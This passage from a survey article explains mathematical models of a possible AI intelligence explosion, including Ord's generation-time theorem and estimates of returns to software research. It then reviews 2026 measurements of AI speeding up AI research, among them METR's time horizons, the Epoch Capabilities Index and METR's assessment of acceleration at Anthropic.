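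Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, rejected models with a finite-time singularity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he suggested that progress is proportional to A log A and argued that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. He also thought that doubly exponential growth was already visible in long-run data.

Ord gives a possible reason for such an equation. If there are A AI researchers, and the others' discoveries make each one slightly more productive, in proportion to log A, then their combined progress is proportional to A log A. He admits that any duplication of work or depletion of easy ideas could push growth out of this narrow range. As long as feedback is instantaneous, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity remains an unusual case.

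### Generation time

Each trip around a real feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl builds up in steps. In AI research, a step can last months or years, because developers have to design and train a new system before it can contribute.

Suppose that each step adds A² to A, starting from 1. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly, but it cannot reach infinity on any date, because a finite number of steps with finite gains gives a finite total. If A instead grows continuously from the same starting value, following dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity at the time the first step would have ended.

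To get a singularity, infinitely many steps have to fit into a finite time. Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough, but the gains need not increase. Meeting the condition on one does not make up for failing the condition on the other. For example, if the generation time has a lower limit above zero, no gains, however large, will produce a singularity.

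Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, when only 2.1 units of time have passed, it has 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the sum of 1/n grows without limit. In the second case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds just 1/n to A. The generation times add up to about 101 units and the gains to infinity, so there is a singularity. Yet after 90 units of time A has risen by only about 230. The theorem is correct, but it concerns behavior at infinity, and the first system is far more worrying for anyone assessing the danger of the next few years.

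Many research projects overlap and some finish every day, which smooths these steps into a curve but doesn't remove the delay. Ord also considers an equation in which today's progress depends on the AI that existed a fixed time ago. It too can produce super-exponential growth but no singularity.

Generation time, the length of one round of self-improvement, is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time it takes ability to double. In Solomonoff's example they are the same, since each round doubles speed. But if every round takes three months and the rounds multiply ability by 2, then by 4, then by 16, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Growth is then super-exponential, but ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord treats such growth as the default when feedback takes time.

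He thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten the generation time arbitrarily. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips might take decades, and a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds. But that affects only a small part of its ability, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

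Ord expects growth to pass through four stages if each round keeps raising ability by a fixed percentage. Growth starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. It becomes super-exponential as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off as it nears a ceiling, so the later part of the curve is logistic.

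Machine intelligence may level off well below the greatest possible level if it reaches the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Defenders of hyperbolic models can accept this, because they claim only that a hyperbola describes a substantial part of the rise better than equally simple curves do.

### What A measures

So far A has stood for ability without being defined, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord shows that the singularity condition avoids part of this problem. If a measure goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so both scales give the same date for a singularity. But whether growth counts as exponential or super-exponential depends on the scale.

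One measure of progress can show a singularity while another does not, if the second has a maximum. Suppose an AI working on a certain kind of task has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If that chance is 1 per cent, the AI has an even chance of finishing a 69-hour task. The task length rises to 693 hours if the chance of a fatal mistake is 0.1 per cent, and to 6,931 hours if it is 0.01 per cent. If the AI stops making fatal mistakes, the length becomes infinite, but its chance of getting through an hour without one has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent.

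The time horizon, a popular measure of AI from the evaluation organisation METR, works in much the same way. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the job. The AI could still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A time horizon that rose sharply towards infinity would therefore not prove that intelligence had done the same. In practice, METR would run out of tasks long before the time horizon became infinite.

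Physicists met a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 contain an infinity at the event horizon and another at the centre. It took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Efficiency might turn out to be a misleading measure, as those coordinates were at the horizon. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited computing power might perfect AI at such problems and still leave it mediocre at problems whose answers can't be scored automatically.

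### Models of a software intelligence explosion

Self-improvement through better hardware is slowed by the time factories need, so recent models concentrate on software. A company could improve its AI with better algorithms, training methods or data and run it on the chips it already has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could do all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

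A toy model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

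Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They call this number r, but it is not the exponent in the rate equation, so we write it as ρ here. If AI labour grows in proportion to software, the exponent is 2 − 1/ρ, so ρ and the exponent both equal 1 at the threshold. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/ρ − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month and ρ stays constant.

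| Returns to software research (ρ) | Exponent in the rate equation | Time to grow 32-fold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 years | 85 years | – |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 10 months | 4.5 years | – |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 3.5 months | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

The first doubling could plausibly be that short. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software's efficiency was doubling about every six months with human researchers. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train an AI to do research could soon run the equivalent of millions of leading researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that this added labor would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

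Researchers estimate ρ by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI obtained 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning to play games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. From these and a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson made a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software. They adjusted upward from the image-recognition figure because it leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after training, each of which might double ρ. Those two adjustments are judgements, and they account for much of the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

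With a fixed supply of chips, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. As the table shows, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at one end of this range and just over three months at the other. Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion at least decently likely without giving a number. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for the loop through better chip designs and manufacturing technology and about 80 per cent for the loop through producing more chips. The arguments behind these percentages are qualitative. The loops that look most likely to keep accelerating also depend most on factories, so their generation times are longer.

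An explosion could also end quickly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Progress does not have to accelerate to pass the three-year threshold. With a ρ of 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

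These probabilities depend heavily on an unknown limit, which the modellers estimated by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, one of the modellers agreed that the uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more probable. It would also make small ones more probable if the extra uncertainty extends in both directions.

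Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled software research together with the rest of the economy. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Ord's theorem applies here too, so growth could follow the model only until the generation time stopped shrinking.

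Automating research may matter less than automating production. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and found that growth rises dramatically if machines can build more machines without human labour. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. This fits the higher probability Forethought gives the chip production loop, though both the loop and the rise in growth depend on machines that can do physical work.

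### Scarce computing power

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use a lot of computing power. The number of researchers and the supply of chips both grew in the past, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in estimates of ρ may have come from the chips. If so, millions of automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

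How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. A common formula for research output with two inputs is

(½L^p + ½E^p)^(1/p)

where L is labour, E is the amount of experimentation, and both start at 1. Suppose that labour increases a thousandfold and experimentation stays the same. If p is 0.5, the two inputs replace each other fairly well and output rises 266-fold. If p is −0.1, it rises 18-fold. If p is −1, it does not even double, however many researchers there are.

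Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If AI becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Labour and experimentation then grow together, so output in the formula rises tenfold whatever the value of p. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing power.

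This reply fails if important discoveries require experiments on the scale of the largest models, because developers who use each efficiency gain to make those models more capable can't run any more of these experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in research. They found that labour replaced it easily when they measured total research computing power, but hardly at all when they measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models. Their data cover only a few companies over about a decade, which is too little to choose between the two results. Eth and Davidson accept that returns could diminish faster on fixed hardware, since researchers used to find easy improvements each time more computing power became available.

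Training time is a separate bottleneck. If a new model takes months to train, AI cannot complete a cycle of self-improvement in a week. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They write that if each training run is somewhat shorter than the last, the runs could approach zero duration. By Ord's theorem, this is not enough for a singularity, because the total training time must also be finite. Runs that start at two months and shrink by a tenth each time take 20 months in total, but runs of 2, 1, ⅔, ½ months and so on add up to an infinite time.

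### What early measurements can show

In the simple rate equation, r equals the elasticity of progress, which is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when ability rises by 1 per cent. A value above 1, measured during the first rounds of self-improvement, would imply a singularity only if the equation continued to hold.

Without this assumption, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity, because the integral of 1/f(A) and the sum of the generation times both depend on their terms all the way to infinity. An elasticity of 1.3 today could fall to 0.5 when researchers have used up a family of methods, and one of 0.8 could rise when AI takes over the last tasks that require people. Even a steadily rising growth rate does not imply a singularity. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent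 in the one after. If this pattern continues, the quantity is about 310 times as large after a year but never has a singularity.

Noise makes the problem worse near the threshold, because measurements of AI ability are rarely precise enough to distinguish exponents just above and below 1. In the table at the beginning, exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 give results of 2.6 and 2.9 after a year. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also recommends watching how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long each generation takes to train. Companies can measure those times directly, without first defining intelligence.

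## Measurements of AI progress and of AI's part in AI research

Researchers have good records of how quickly AI systems improve, because the systems are evaluated on many public tests. The reasons for the improvement are much harder to establish. Determining whether AI is speeding up its own development depends largely on data that only AI companies hold, and some of them began to share it in 2026.

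### The time horizon

METR calculates its time horizon from a set of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to their successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person a time t, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR also reads an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers this the more useful figure for deciding how much work to give an AI without checking it. It is always much shorter. If b is 1, for example, it is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

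A 12-hour time horizon does not mean that an AI works for 12 hours, because the 12 hours are a skilled person's working time.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, traces the trend through the company's Claude models. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic says the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven months. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, although METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

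The trend has clearly become steeper since 2024, but Anthropic's three figures don't show it continuing to steepen. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first of the two years they cover and eightfold in the second.

METR can no longer follow the trend with its current tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If an AI completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. METR also chose tasks with clear criteria for success, which lets an AI check its own work while working. Much of what people do in a 16-hour project, such as working out what a client wants, cannot be checked this way.

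### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on individual benchmarks often rise quickly. SWE-bench asks an AI to fix real bugs in open-source software, and according to Anthropic, models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks an AI to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, scores rose from about 20 per cent to nearly the maximum in fifteen months.

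The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many such benchmarks. Its method assumes that an AI's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the AI's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Epoch estimates C for every AI, and D and s for every benchmark, from all the available scores at once. It can therefore compare two systems that never took the same test, provided that other systems link them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

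The formula shows why scores on single benchmarks jump while the index rises steadily. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.22. If the best system started at 135 points and gained 15 points a year, its score would rise from about 4 per cent to 50 per cent after one year and 96 per cent after two, without any change in the pace of progress.

On Epoch AI's public index of AI capabilities, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 points, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it puts the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on this index sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

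Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points. A steady rise of 15 points a year is therefore equivalent to exponential growth in computing power, with a tenfold increase each year. Some of the improvement comes from larger computers, and the rest from better algorithms.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

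These tests don't show who did the work behind the improvement. Anthropic has published the most about this. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is a share of lines, so it doesn't measure how much time people saved or how much of the thinking they still did. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

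Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Other tests are closer to research. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these gains depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and warns against expecting the same speed-up in real training.

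In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

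Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is a sign of improvement, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked those 129 moments for the researchers' bad choices.

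In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated, more broadly, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

A company can hand a large share of its work to AI without speeding up by nearly as much. Anthropic has noticed this with code, because its engineers can't review changes as fast as Claude writes them. It now also uses Claude to review code, and estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

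### Trials with developers and researchers

Developers' own estimates can be a poor measure of how AI affects their productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without permission to use AI. They expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards the developers still believed that it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

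These developers knew their projects very well and used AI tools from early 2025, so the result doesn't apply to beginners, new projects or later AI. The difference between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more here, because it casts doubt on self-reported gains.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought these estimates of the time saved were probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others did not submit the tasks they least wanted to do without it. This would remove many of the tasks for which AI helped most. Trials that compare work with and without AI get harder to run as AI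 becomes more useful, and METR decided to change the design of the experiment.

METR then surveyed technical workers, who reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's similar survey of its staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing, and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

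Open-ended research has no answer key, so the best available judges are often people who worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's finding that its models are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research to do.

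### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

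METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment but had free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic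 made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it drops to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. METR explains the drop by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

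METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, which helps explain why outsiders had seen no such acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He lists rising estimates: at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR.

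METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have reached roughly 1.2 without it. The 80 per cent estimate depends on how METR's staff weighed the evidence, and other people can't repeat the calculation.

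The main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is its redactions. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said the exact amount was hard to determine.

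Staff who used the company's best internal model reported in October that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual employees can speed up far more than the company does. If AI made 45 per cent of a company's work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's work as a whole would go only 1.7 times as fast.

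METR adds two reasons its estimate might be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Still, this is by far the best evidence yet that AI speeds up AI research, because METR saw the company's data and did not rely on what employees believed. Anthropic had put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR's best estimate is a factor of about two overall and somewhat less for the part due to AI.

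### When acceleration would sustain itself

A company can double its pace and then stop accelerating. In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues published a threshold at which acceleration would continue by itself. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones. In most industries this loop is weak, because each advance uses up easy ideas. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

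Nobody can measure all of these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors that someone might measure:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. An earlier study found that the computing power needed to reach a given level fell by two-thirds each year, so efficiency tripled. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples each year, based on the growth in staff and in computing power for experiments, which makes the ratio 1. For the last factor they use 6.5, the number of index points that a model gains when the natural logarithm of its training computing power rises by one. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research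 effort for each index point.

If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the index rises by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, that rise increases effort by about 1 per cent. The extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 1 per cent more efficient, and the loop repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did not raise engineers' productivity at the time of the first model and had quadrupled it by the time of the second, as Anthropic's staff had reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

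A loop below the threshold can still more than double the long-run effect of each advance, although the acceleration never sustains itself. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms brings another 0.6 per cent, which brings 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. METR's finding of a doubled pace therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

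The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. The table shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same. The growth rates for algorithms come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the fivefold growth in effort is hypothetical.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
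| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

Under the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left out this kind of effort because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it.

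The factor of 6.5 is also questionable, because it comes from models with more training computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the index in the same way. They cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If so, algorithmic progress can't simply be treated as equivalent to more computing power.

The paper's calibration also leaves out the wider economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, data and staff, so the full loop is stronger, but slower, than the one measured. In a METR research note, two of the paper's authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

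Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay there. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Total efficiency can then at most double, however good that process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could improve at an accelerating rate in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but slowly elsewhere.

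### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Twelve days after the paper came out, the futurist Ramez Naam gave a much more sceptical estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), writing that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is less than a factor of two. Naam credits the model in his diagram of the loop to the same paper, so the disagreement is probably over the numbers put into the model.

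Numbers from the paper can easily produce a gap of Naam's size. The 9 per cent figure is based on the assumption that making engineers four times as productive quadruples all research effort, but research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour supplies a third of research effort, the gain falls to about 3 per cent per point, a fifth of what the loop requires. If engineers actually became only twice as productive, the gain falls further, to about 1.4 per cent, roughly a tenth of the requirement.

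Another calculation gives the same range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by an estimate of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. If the share were a tenth, the gain would be 1.5 to 3 per cent per point. But at a share of half, the higher estimate would bring the loop to the threshold, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the share could rise quickly. Naam may well be right about the average strength of the loop up to September 2026, but a company can strengthen the loop within months by giving AI more of its research.

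He also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's report has since weakened that argument. His point about diminishing returns is stronger, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with it, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

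### Is the loop getting stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the loop is strengthening because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The polls at Anthropic also support this view. If productivity did double between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October 2026, and the new model was no more than five points ahead, the gain per point would be at least about 15 per cent. METR's doubts about those polls apply here too, and doubling individual output would again less than double total research effort.

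METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It said it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics. He writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has many results that can be reached with enough persistence. The comparison works best for problems where the AI can tell quickly and with little computation whether it has succeeded. A proof checker can verify a proof without training a model, but researchers may need months of training to learn whether a promising change to a large model helped.

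The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI progress to look closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI will become central to AI research, but argues that some of the gain from each round of improvement is lost to friction. AI can automate only narrow tasks, such as lowering a single error measure on a test set, whereas the best researchers combine many ideas and balance many measures at once. Lambert writes that most of the difficulty in the last stages of training is getting the final few per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

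He also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to try the same solutions. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds support for this doubt in experiments with groups of agents. Adding agents solves many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. There have been few experiments, and Naam expects to revise his view as more results come in.

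Lambert's third source of friction is that people will still decide who gets the computing power. Companies spend billions of dollars on it, and he thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems use it for unsupervised experiments.

Anthropic argues that Claude can speed up AI research even if it never learns to choose good research questions. Most progress in AI, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. People who spend all their time setting direction can direct far more work. This is a good argument for faster research but a weaker one for sustained acceleration, because the number of good directions would still depend on people.

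Whether Lambert is right also depends on the scale used. Epoch's index rose in a straight line, by 15 points a year, up to September 2026. This fits his forecast, even though the computing power needed to match that progress grows tenfold a year. Anthropic's scores have risen at an increasing rate over the past year, which goes against his forecast, but friction may only appear once companies have made the easiest improvements.

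Experiments could test these arguments better than additional curves could. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its research teams and compare their results. Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, so they propose varying AI labour instead. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

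## How singularity forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Nobody has yet run such experiments, so people who want a date for the singularity still rely heavily on forecasters' judgement. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. The formula that predicted an infinite population in November 2026 gave a number for every year, so its failure was clear. Most forecasters use ordinary words instead of numbers, so much of the argument is about what they meant.

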